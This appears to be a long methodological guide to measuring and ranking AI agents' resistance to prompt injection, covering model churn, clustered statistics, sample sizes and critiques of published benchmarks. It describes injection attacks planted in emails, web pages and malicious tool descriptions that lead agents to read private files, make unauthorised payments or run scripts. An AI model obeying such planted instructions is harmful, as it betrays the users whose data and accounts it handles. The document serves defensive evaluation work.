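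| System prompt (the vendor's standing instructions) | Claude Opus 4.8 has its own prompt in the Claude apps | Anthropic publishes the prompt, and developers who use the API write their own |

Anthropic changed web fetching in October to reduce the risk of data leaks. This could lower an agent's ASR in data-theft scenarios without any change to the model.

The models available in a product can even depend on how the customer signs in. According to the Serbian edition of its release notes, *Белешке о издању* (2026), OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex on 31 August for people who signed in with ChatGPT but kept it for those who used an API key. Access to a model can also be interrupted. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and announced on 1 July that it had restored access, so a test planned for late June might have lost the model partway through.

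There seems to be hardly any research on how successive releases of one harness change an agent's behaviour. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) shows how much an update could affect. It lists 30 decisions that a harness makes, including which commands may run without asking, which rules survive when it summarises a conversation, and how it marks outside text as data. Joshi checked his own harness against the list and found that 11 items held, 14 failed (including the one on marking outside text) and 5 remained untested. He didn't compare one release with the next, but a tester could do so by running the same model in the old and new versions of a harness on the same scenarios.

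### How quickly a ranking goes out of date

The table shows how long some of the main models remained the newest of their kind. The dates are when each model reached the API, except that the last row ends on 17 November, when OpenAI published its GPT-6.2 system card.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Replaced by | Days as the newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | Opus 4.8 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | Opus 5 | 57 |
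| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Opus 5.5 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Fable 5.1 | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Fable 5.2 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | GPT-5.5 | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | GPT-6 Astra | 56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | GPT-6.2 | 75 |

Cheaper models can change even faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later.

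A comparison goes out of date as soon as either vendor releases a new model. Between 16 April and 17 November, after the releases on the first day, the two vendors released seven new Opus models or OpenAI flagships, about one every 31 days. A ranking of the newest Opus model against OpenAI's newest flagship, made on a random day in that period, would have stayed current for about 20 days on average. The July comparison of Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol stayed current for 41 days, until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

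Superseded models usually remain available through the API for much longer. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 24 July 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Opus 5. A developer who has pinned a model version can therefore keep using an old ranking, but someone who installs a finished product will often get a newer model than the one ranked.

Vendors also eventually retire the models. Dziemian and colleagues published the Arena's results in March 2026. Anthropic scheduled one of the 13 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for retirement on 30 November, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI's policy is to give six months' notice for most models, three months for specialised ones and sometimes only two weeks for previews, so previews are a poor choice for a long test.

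### Newer models are sometimes less resistant

A new model may be less resistant to injections than the one it replaces. OpenAI's connector score, for example, fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 to 96.3% for GPT-5.5. The blogger thezvi gives the same two scores in *GPT 5.5* and adds 97.1% for GPT-5.2, so the failure rate went from 2.9% to 0.2% and then to 3.7%.

The drop for GPT-5.5 is probably not chance. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, 0.998 implies at least 400 or so attempts, because one success in fewer attempts would have produced a lower score. With 400 attempts on each model, the scores would mean about one successful attack against GPT-5.4 and 15 against GPT-5.5. Luck could explain that gap only if many of the attempts repeated the same few attacks. However, thezvi thinks 0.998 is too high for a realistic test.

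OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that its scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. Comparing two models within one card is therefore safer than taking each model's score from its own launch card.

Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was also "somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic contexts", including prompt injection, according to its system card. VentureBeat reported that the decline included coding, but that the success rate of browser attacks without safeguards had fallen with each generation. A company that used Claude for coding and browsing could therefore have become less safe in coding and safer in the browser with the same upgrade.

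INFUSE, by Nguyen and colleagues, also found changes in both directions. The ASR rose from 17.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but fell from 18.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Without an attack, the newer Gemini model completed 92.5% of tasks, compared with 67.5% for the older one. Its ASR may therefore be higher partly because it reaches more payloads and is better able to carry them out.

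### Running a test while products change

INFUSE also shows what can go wrong when a vendor withdraws a model. Anthropic announced on 19 February 2026 that it would retire Claude 3 Haiku, and did so on 20 April. By then, Nguyen and colleagues had run 519 attacks on the model but none of its clean runs. It completed 24.7% of its tasks under attack, but without clean runs for comparison, nobody can tell whether the attacks disrupted its work or the model was just weak.

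The Arena had the opposite problem, because Dziemian and colleagues added GPT-5.1 at the start of the second of two main waves. GPT-5.1's ASR therefore covers only that wave's scenarios, and attackers had already practised during the first wave. GPT-5's ASR covers both waves, so comparing the two models on second-wave attempts alone would be fairer. Another model, SecAlign 70B, was temporarily unavailable during the competition.

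A tester can avoid most of these problems with a fixed routine:

1. Look up every retirement date before starting, and run the clean and attacked versions of each scenario close together. If a model disappears, the finished scenarios will still be usable.
2. Record the versions and settings with every attempt. The record should include the product version, the model name that the service returns, the harness and tool versions, the sign-in method, the thinking level, the permissions, any optional filters and the time.
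3. Turn off automatic updates where the product allows it.
4. Test all the products over the same days in mixed order. One way is to give every product one attempt at a scenario, in random order, before moving on to the next.
5. Run a small fixed set of payloads against every product at the start and end of the test.
6. If a product's results on the fixed set shift, stop the test or split its results at the date of the change.
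7. Publish the test dates with the ranking, along with a date on which it expires.

The fixed set works best if its payloads succeed about half the time against the product. Payloads that almost never succeed will probably keep failing after an update, so they reveal little about what changed. Individual results will vary even if the product stays the same. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. The tester should therefore compare totals. With 100 attempts at the start and 100 at the end, chance will rarely move a rate of about 50% by more than 14 percentage points, so a set of that size can detect only large changes.

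The same set can reveal faults in the test itself if the tester also runs it on an open-weight model hosted on their own computer. Nobody else can update that model, so a shift in its results would point to a change in the environment or the judge. This is particularly useful when people write the attacks. In the Arena, successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered widely effective templates, which might otherwise have looked like a change in the models.

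Clean runs can also give early warning. If an agent suddenly takes twice as many steps to finish the same task, or starts asking for permission where it didn't before, the vendor has probably changed something.

A sensible rule is for a ranking to expire when any vendor changes its model, safeguards or default settings, or after two months if none does, which is close to the typical gap between releases in 2026. If the recorded versions haven't changed by then, the tester can rerun the fixed set and extend the expiry date if the results hold.

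### An update on the sixth day

In a hypothetical comparison, a tester makes 40 injection attempts a day on each of two products, A and B, for ten days. Between days five and six, A's vendor adds a filter without announcing it.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, days 1–5 | 24 of 200 (12%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Successful attacks, days 6–10 | 2 of 200 (1%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
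| Successful attacks, all ten days | 26 of 400 (6.5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Fixed set at the start | 46 of 100 | 44 of 100 |
| Fixed set at the end | 18 of 100 | 47 of 100 |

Anyone who installs the products on day eleven will find A more resistant to these attacks, even though B did slightly better in the ten-day totals. A's total of 6.5% averages two versions, neither of which had that rate.

The fixed set shows that A changed, because its rate fell by 28 points while B's moved by 3, well within chance. The tester then has to find out when A changed, preferably from separate evidence such as a new version number in the log or a date from the vendor. Splitting the results wherever the scores seem to drop would exaggerate the change, because some runs of days look good or bad by luck. If there is no separate evidence, the tester should discard A's results and test both products again.

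If the log shows that A changed after day five, the tester can base the current ranking on days 6–10 and run another 200 attempts on each product to reach the planned total. The results from days 1–5 are still worth publishing as a comparison with the old version of A.

The mistake could have been much worse if the tester had not mixed the order of the tests. Testing A for the first five days and B for the last five would have given rates of about 12% for A and 5% for B, so B would have looked clearly better. With B tested first, the rates would have been about 1% for A and 5% for B, and A would have looked better.

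### Linking one round to the next

Buyers may want to compare a product tested in September with one tested in March that is no longer available. They can if both rounds included some of the same scenarios, with the same payloads and scoring. The comparison should use only those shared scenarios, because the rest of the September test may have been harder.

A product tested in both rounds can show how much harder the new scenarios are. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts on the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark and 27.0% of the time on the September version. Its odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing) rose from 0.25 to 0.37, a factor of about 1.5. If Opus 5's odds rose by the same factor, its failure rate would go from 2.0% on the July version to about 2.9% on the September version, where GPT-6 Astra's rate was 8.5%.

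This estimate is rough because it assumes that the new attacks raised the odds equally for both vendors' models, and that nothing else differed between Anthropic's test and OpenAI's. With three or four shared products, the tester could check whether the odds had changed by a similar factor for each. If they hadn't, no single adjustment could link the rounds reliably. Dziemian and colleagues plan new scenarios for each round of the Arena, so the only link between consecutive rounds may be the models that appear in both.

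Shared scenarios become less useful over time, as vendors tune products to them and nearly every product comes to resist them. The original test conditions can also become impossible to repeat. Most of the Arena's models ran with thinking off, but Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5 don't allow that. INFUSE used the setting that makes a model's replies vary least, but GPT-6 Astra and recent Claude models no longer accept custom values for it. Some new Claude models also reject the older version of Anthropic's computer-use tool on most platforms.

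The models used as judges also get retired. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini, the only judge used for INFUSE's published rates, on 14 January 2027. To score both rounds with a new judge, a tester needs the full logs, not just the verdicts.

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models prevents researchers from using them in comparative studies. Researchers can apply to Anthropic for continued access to some retired models, and Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. An open-weight model will always be available, but testers can't use it to measure how much harder a new round is if almost every attack already succeeds against it.

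One workable plan is to carry about a quarter of the scenarios into each new round and retire each scenario after two or three rounds. Neighbouring rounds will then always share some scenarios, though distant ones won't. Comparing the first round with the fifth would take four links between neighbouring rounds, and the errors add up. If each link could be off by 30%, and the errors are independent, the full comparison could be off by about 70%.

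## How many tests are needed and how to compare results

Running one payload ten times in one scenario teaches a tester less than running ten different payloads in ten scenarios, because the first few repeats already suggest how the rest will turn out. The usual formula for a confidence interval treats every result as independent, so the interval it gives for repeated runs is too narrow.

### Attempts that resemble each other

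Runs of one scenario tend to end the same way because the task, the page and the payload don't change. Rewordings of one payload also tend to succeed or fail together, as do attacks by one person, who has favourite tricks and a certain level of skill. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an ASR, compared with the same number of independent attempts:

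design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts in each cluster, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. It ranges from 0, where runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, to 1, where every run of a scenario ends the same way and repeating it adds no information.

The Auto Mode test had 72 scenarios with ten runs each. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario (ρ) is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 720 attempts carry about as much information as 131 independent ones. The confidence interval should be about 2.3 times (√5.5) as wide as the one the usual formula gives.

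A ρ of 0.5 is realistic. For example, a product that fails half the time in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the others has a ρ of 0.47. In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5, about 48 of 1,290 attack attempts succeeded, all in about 12 of the 129 scenarios. ρ was somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on how the successes were spread over those 12 scenarios.

Other clusters can matter much more or much less. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured ρ in tests of ability and found 0.74 for maths questions generated from the same template, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. Scores on 100 maths questions from ten templates varied more than three times as much as scores on 100 questions from 100 templates. Rewordings of one payload are probably more like the maths questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024)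 found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) on a reading test in which many questions shared a passage.

### What a result of zero rules out

In the Auto Mode test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 720 attempts. The true rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, we can look for the p at which 720 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

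(1 − p)^720 = 0.05

The answer is about 0.4%. For any large number of attempts, the limit is close to 3 divided by that number. But if only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit is about 4%. (Two-sided intervals, which are more usual for other results, would reach about 0.5% and 5%.)

The right limit depends on whether the claim is about these 72 scenarios or about similar ones too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's performance on the items in a benchmark from its performance on the wider population of similar items. NIST's summary of this work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The 0.4% limit holds for the average over these 72 scenarios, because the repeated runs show how the product behaves in each. For similar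 scenarios that the tester didn't write, the limit is between 0.4% and 4%, depending on ρ. A test with no successful attacks can't be used to estimate ρ, so 4% is the safer figure for a buyer.

The upper limit on an agent's rate of unauthorised actions can depend heavily on whether repeated runs of the same task count as independent. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) reports 288 runs of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 in which the agent took no unauthorised action. The runs used only 24 different tasks, so the upper limit is 1% if every run counts as independent, but about 12% if only the tasks do.

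When every result is zero, some statistical software reports an interval from 0% to 0%, because resampling a list of zeros always gives zero. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) got this interval for Claude Sonnet 5 and sensibly reported the zero without treating the interval as informative.

Both limits apply only to attacks in the test set. Rehberger's attack on Opus 5 in Auto Mode worked in 10 of 15 runs, which doesn't contradict even the 0.4% limit, because that attack wasn't in the set.

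### How many scenarios to write

The number of attempts needed depends mostly on the smallest difference that the tester wants to detect. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time against one product and 4% against another. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is called 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the products are equal. The number of independent attempts per product is

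n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96] ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Rarer attacks need larger tests. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 attempts per product, while telling 10% from 20% takes about 200.

Clustering increases these numbers. The next table shows the cost of telling 2% from 4% when ρ is 0.5.

| Runs per scenario | Design effect | Attempts per product | Scenarios |
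|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1,710 | 855 |
| 5 | 3 | 3,420 | 684 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 6,270 | 627 |

Even with unlimited runs, the tester would need 570 scenarios. Miller explains that part of the chance error comes from which questions the tester chose, and part from variation in the model's answers to each question. Repeating the questions reduces only the second part. If scenarios are hard to write and attempts are easy to run, going from one run to five is worthwhile, but going from five to ten saves only 57 scenarios and nearly doubles the attempts. A tester who wants to measure success within k attempts will need more runs for that reason alone.

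Miller advises against reducing noise by setting the model to give less varied replies, because this changes the behaviour under test and can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repetition can't reduce. Nguyen and colleagues used such a setting in INFUSE.

Few injection benchmarks have hundreds of scenarios. With 72 scenarios, ten runs of each, and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, a test has 80% power to distinguish an attack success rate of 2% from one of about 10%, but it can't reliably distinguish 2% from 4%. Most published gaps of one or two percentage points between strong products are therefore weak evidence that the products would differ on new scenarios, even if the results come from thousands of attempts.

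The tester can estimate ρ from an earlier round or a small pilot. In Qiu's programming tests, results from ten earlier systems predicted to within 3% how much clustering would widen the spread of a typical new system's score, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. The prediction was less reliable for individual systems, so it makes sense to plan for a ρ somewhat higher than the estimate.

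### Comparing two products on the same scenarios

Running both products on the same scenarios makes the comparison more precise, because the difficulty of scenarios that are hard for every product largely cancels out. In this invented example, each product runs once in each of 200 scenarios.

| | B resisted | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A resisted | 176 | 14 |
| A failed | 4 | 6 |

Attacks succeeded 10 times against A (5%) and 20 times against B (10%). The 182 scenarios where both products had the same result don't help determine which is more resistant. In the other 18, B failed alone 14 times and A failed alone 4 times. If the products were equally resistant, each of the 18 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen about 3% of the time, which is the p-value from McNemar's test.

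Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would have given a p-value of about 0.06. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 9 percentage points with pairing, and from just below 0 to 10 without it.

The same breakdown is useful when there is no clear winner. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 90 attacks in both Claude Code and Codex CLI. Of these, 20 worked in Claude Code and 16 in Codex CLI, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.52. Their test statistic implies that 7 attacks worked in both harnesses, 13 only in Claude Code and 9 only in Codex CLI. Although the totals are similar, 22 of the 29 successful attacks worked in only one harness.

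McNemar's test needs one result per product in each scenario. With several runs, the tester can resample whole scenarios instead, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. For each scenario, subtract A's success rate from B's.
2. Draw scenarios at random from the list, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Average the differences over the drawn scenarios.
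4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

The unit to resample should be the largest group whose members resemble each other. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, resamples whole cases because each generates several queries. Sometimes attempts belong to two kinds of group at once. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) combines attacker goals with user contexts and resamples both.

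The cluster bootstrap works poorly with few clusters. In Qiu's tests, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten maths templates, 53% with two code repositories and never with one. Widening the ordinary interval using a ρ from earlier data raised this to between 93% and 98%. StakeBench has 13 templates, which is close to the range where this problem appears.

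Publishing the results for each scenario lets readers run these tests themselves. In the Auto Mode comparison, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex failed 42 times in 720 attempts and Opus 5 never did. Those 42 failures must have come from at least five scenarios. The paired test on scenarios would give a p-value of 0.06 if they came from five and 0.03 if they came from six. The result probably isn't luck, since it would be surprising for Sol to fail nearly every time in five scenarios and never in the other 67, but the published totals don't rule out that pattern.

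### The Arena's interval for tool use

Dziemian and colleagues published an interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for tool-calling agents. The usual formula gives an interval that narrow only with about 90,000 independent attempts, so they appear to have treated every attempt as independent.

The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the competition's activity. If the tool-use attempts followed the same pattern and those 50 people contributed equally, each made about 1,600 attempts. When clusters differ in size, the m in the design effect is an average that gives large clusters more weight. Here it is about 1,400, so even a tiny ρ greatly increases the design effect.

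| ρ between participants | Typical distance of a participant's success rate from the average | Design effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | 4.7–5.0% |
| 0.01 | 2 points | 15 | 4.3–5.4% |
| 0.05 | 5 points | 71 | 3.6–6.0% |

A typical distance of 2 points would be modest for a contest open to both novices and experts. Dziemian and colleagues also found five groups of nearly identical successful attacks, and in four of them a single person wrote every attack. The true interval is therefore probably at least four times as wide as the published one. An interval for tool-calling agents in general would be wider still, because the competition had only 18 tool-use scenarios.

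The main ranking would stay the same even with much wider confidence intervals, because the gap between 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is so large. Smaller gaps between neighbouring models are less certain. Resampling participants, while keeping each person's attempts on all the models together, would show which of those gaps remain.

### Ranking several products

Five products make ten pairs. If all five were equally resistant and the tester checked each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as about 40%. Holm's method corrects for this. The tester sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by 10, the next by 9 and so on, and declares differences until a result exceeds 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it only limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences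 declared. It suits a long list of exploratory comparisons better than a headline ranking.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a ranking even when the test is large. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) re-examined the published scores of nine models on a 14,042-question knowledge test. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, though each would have been significant at the 5% level if tested alone. A paired test on the individual answers might have separated more of the models, but Chandrahas had only the total scores.

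A ranking should show this uncertainty. The tester can run the cluster bootstrap, drawing the same scenarios for every product, and rank the products in each draw. *Beyond Detection* (2026) also uses the same draws for every model. If product A comes first in 70% of draws and second in the rest, its published rank should be "1–2". Rank ranges are better than tied groups because A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly better than C.

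Overlapping ranks don't show that two products are equally good, since the ranks of almost any two products will overlap in a small test. To claim a tie, the tester has to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter. If differences under 2 percentage points don't matter and the interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 1.5, the products are equivalent by that standard. If the interval runs from −3 to 5, the result is inconclusive.

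Adding scenarios won't make every ranking reliable. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) scored from 0 to 1 how well rankings on 22 agent benchmarks would hold up under new test conditions. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised the model rankings' scores by at most 0.10, because the benchmarks covered too few harnesses. The benchmarks measured ability, not resistance to injection, but the same statistical reasoning applies. Testers should spend their budget on scenarios when ranking finished products, but spend some of it on harnesses when ranking models.

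Confidence intervals also leave out errors that affect every attempt. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) changed the names or descriptions of tools in existing benchmarks but kept the attacker's goal and the scoring the same. In one benchmark, giving a tool a threatening name lowered the ASR by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini but by 4.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the name alone changed the gap between the two models by about 7 points. The choice of judge can also introduce error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ignoring variation between judge models and prompts made standard errors 53–70% too small. A tester can check for both problems by repeating part of the test with different tool names and a different judge.

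### Separate results for surfaces and harms

An average over surfaces depends on how much each surface counts. In this invented example, the order of the products depends on the weights.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR by email | 1% | 5% |
| ASR on web pages | 8% | 3% |
| Average, equal weights | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Average, 80% email and 20% web | 2.4% | 4.6% |

The second average is more useful to a company whose agents mostly read email. If the tester publishes the first two rows, each buyer can apply their own weights. An ASR over all attempts is also weighted, even if nobody chose the weights, because surfaces with more attempts count for more. In the Arena, participants decided where to attack. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 0.6% with tools and 1.1% when operating a graphical interface, so its overall rate depended partly on how often participants chose each one.

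Comparisons should also account for the severity of successful attacks. Suppose that in 200 attempts each, attackers get product A to write nine misleading summaries and make one unauthorised payment, and get product B to write four misleading summaries and make four unauthorised payments. A has the higher attack success rate (ASR), at 5% against 4%, but most companies would prefer it because it made fewer unauthorised payments. A tester could combine the two harms by giving each a weight, such as 1 for a summary and 50 for a payment, which gives totals of 59 for A and 204 for B. The weights are a judgement about the buyer's business, so the counts should always appear next to the totals.

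Dividing the results into categories leaves little data in each. If a test of 72 scenarios covers three surfaces and three levels of severity equally, each combination has eight scenarios. If no attack succeeds in those eight, the upper limit on the success rate for similar scenarios is still about 31%, even with ten runs of each. A table full of zeros could therefore hide a serious weakness. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of injection detectors, gives no severity figure where a detector missed fewer than ten attacks. For rare and serious harms, publishing the count with its upper limit is better than leaving it out, and writing more scenarios for those harms at the start is better still.

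### Fixing the analysis before seeing results

A tester who has already fixed the threat model and the main measure can still influence the result through the statistics. Resampling by attempt instead of by scenario, dropping crashed runs or testing only the most promising pair could each turn a tie into a win. The written plan should therefore also include:

- the unit to resample, and the ρ that the tester assumed when choosing the sample size
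- the comparisons that will support the headline, and the correction for making several of them
- the smallest difference that matters to a buyer
- the number of scenarios and runs, and what happens to missing runs
- when the tester will look at the results

Checking results early and stopping at the first significant difference makes false alarms more likely. If two products are equal and the tester checks at five evenly spaced points, the chance of seeing a "significant" difference at least once is about 14% instead of 5%. The simplest rule is to analyse the results only after completing the planned number of attempts. A tester who may need to stop early can use a stricter significance threshold at each check.

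*Decision Hijacking*, for example, registered 2 percentage points as the smallest effect of interest for its two main contrasts, and treated any call answered by a different model version as a failure. Unplanned analyses are still worth publishing if they are labelled as unplanned. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its main tests and reported the others separately as exploratory.

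The tester can also check the whole analysis by running one product twice and comparing the results as if they came from two different products. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison between two samples from the same model, where any difference must be due to chance. If the analysis finds a clear winner between the two runs, the tester should look for a mistake, such as a wrong resampling unit or an environment that changed between the runs, before comparing real products.

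## Reading and reporting published comparisons

Published rankings disagree about some well-known models, so a buyer's choice could depend on which study they read. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of 13 models, and GPT-5.1 was among the more resistant. In ClawSafety, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-lowest ASR of five models, and GPT-5.1 had the highest.

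### Four rankings side by side

The table includes two results from the Arena because Dziemian and colleagues also reran a collection of successful attacks on every model. LivePI and ClawSafety both tested models in OpenClaw.

| Test | Models | Lowest ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, competition | 13 | Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% |
| Arena, successful attacks rerun | 15 | Claude Opus 4.5, 2.5% | Qwen3 VL 235B, 53% |
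| ClawSafety | 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 40.0% | GPT-5.1, 75.0% |
| LivePI | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, 10.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 29.6% |

A Claude model had the lowest attack success rate in each of the three studies, even though they used different scenarios, payloads and success rules. Agreement across such different tests is better evidence than a narrow confidence interval from any one of them.

The rates can't be compared between rows. Sonnet 4.6's rate in ClawSafety is 80 times Opus 4.5's rate in the Arena, but the Arena's total includes every draft that participants tried and abandoned, while ClawSafety refined its payloads before scoring them.

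Chance probably doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rank in opposite orders in ClawSafety and the Arena competition. In ClawSafety, attacks succeeded in 90 of 120 cases against GPT-5.1 and 66 of 120 against Gemini, a difference of 20 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 8 to 32. GPT-5.1 also had the highest rate in all five professional fields. Its Arena rank is less certain, because it joined late and faced the fewest attempts. But GPT models also did comparatively well in the rerun, which didn't depend on when a model joined.

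### Why two models swap places

The surface can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.1 had the highest attack success rate on all three of ClawSafety's surfaces. On email, attacks succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 55% of the time against Gemini. In the Arena, Gemini did especially badly when operating a graphical interface, which ClawSafety didn't test. But Dziemian and colleagues note that Gemini would still have ranked last without those scenarios.

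The Arena's concealment rule is also unlikely to be the cause. Even when concealment is ignored, Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, while the most resistant models, including GPT-5, did so in 1–3%. But the two studies also define success differently in other ways. ClawSafety counted some attacks as successful when a planted value ended up in a draft email, whereas most Arena scenarios required a particular tool call. A model could resist making harmful tool calls but still copy planted values into documents.

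The harness may affect which model does better, but the evidence is weak. Kimi K2.5 did better than a GPT model in both ClawSafety and LivePI, which ran the models in OpenClaw. In the Arena, which gave models a recorded conversation to continue, the GPT models did better than Kimi K2. A poor fit between OpenClaw and GPT models could explain the difference, but so could the different model versions in the tests. ClawSafety ran only Sonnet 4.6 in more than one harness, so its data can't confirm that the harness is responsible.

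The set-ups also differ in conversation length. ClawSafety's conversations ran to 64 turns. When Wei and colleagues shortened a sample of financial cases to 10 turns, the ASR fell from 95.0% to 75.0% for GPT-5.1 and from 77.5% to 50.0% for Sonnet 4.6. They didn't repeat this with Gemini.

Differences in payloads could also explain the swap. Gemini's rate was by far the highest in the Arena when people attacked it directly, but Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) had higher rates than Gemini (45%) in the rerun. In ClawSafety, three web attacks that differed only in wording produced three different outcomes against Sonnet 4.6. Wei and colleagues refined their payloads against "frontier models", which they don't name in their main text. If they used GPT-5.1 more than Gemini, GPT-5.1 would probably look worse than it should.

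The effect of thinking mode is also hard to separate from other differences between the models. In the Arena, Gemini had thinking on and GPT-5.1 had it off. ClawSafety doesn't report thinking settings in its main text.

Given the published data, surface and concealment are therefore unlikely to be the main causes, but the data don't separate the effects of the harness, the payloads and thinking. Running GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro three times on each of ClawSafety's 120 cases in a second harness would take 720 runs and show whether OpenClaw is responsible. The test has to happen before OpenAI shuts down GPT-5.1 in April 2027. Meanwhile, a buyer can rely on either ranking only for a set-up similar to the one that produced it.

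### Tests of coding and desktop applications

Tests of finished products are closer to what a buyer needs, but they tend to be small. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) reports November 2025 tests of seven applications that support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The payloads were in the descriptions that came with a malicious tool.

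The researchers tested each application with four attacks, designed to read private files, record the user's activity, display a deceptive link, and run a script from the internet. They labelled a result "unsafe" if the attack finished undetected, "partial" if it ran with warnings or limits, and "safe" if something prevented it.

| Application | Model | Safe | Partial | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
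| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | Several, on the default setting | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A companion paper, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), converts these labels into attack success rates of 0% for Claude Desktop and 100% for Cursor. Its description of the procedure doesn't give the number of times each attack was run. If each of the four attacks was run once, the 95% confidence interval is 0% to 60% for Claude Desktop and 40% to 100% for Cursor. A paired test gives a p-value of 0.125, so with four attacks even the largest possible difference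 isn't statistically significant.

The labels also don't support the published ranking. Huang and colleagues call Claude Desktop and Cline the most secure applications. But Cline ran the script from the internet, arguably the most dangerous of the four actions, while Claude Code, Continue and Gemini CLI had no unsafe results.

The companion paper concludes that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, because the same model behaved differently in different applications. It says every application except Gemini CLI ran Sonnet 4.5, but its list of set-ups shows that Langflow ran Opus 4 and Cursor ran several models. Cursor's results could therefore come from its harness, its models or both.

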